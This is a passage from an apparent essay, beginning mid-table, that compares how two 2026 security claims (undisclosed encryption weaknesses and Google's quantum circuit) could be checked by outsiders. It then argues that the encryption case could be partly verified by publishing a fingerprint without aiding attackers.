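| Secret encryption weaknesses, 2026 | No outside reviewer named | Unknown | None published | Companies brought their own upgrades forward | No release date |
| Google's quantum circuit, 2026 | Nobody; anyone could check | A proof, but not the circuit | Critics published freely | — | An outsider matched it in two months |

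The secret encryption weaknesses are among the most urgent of these cases and the hardest to check. But the companies and agencies could answer the first three checks and publish a fingerprint without helping an attacker much.
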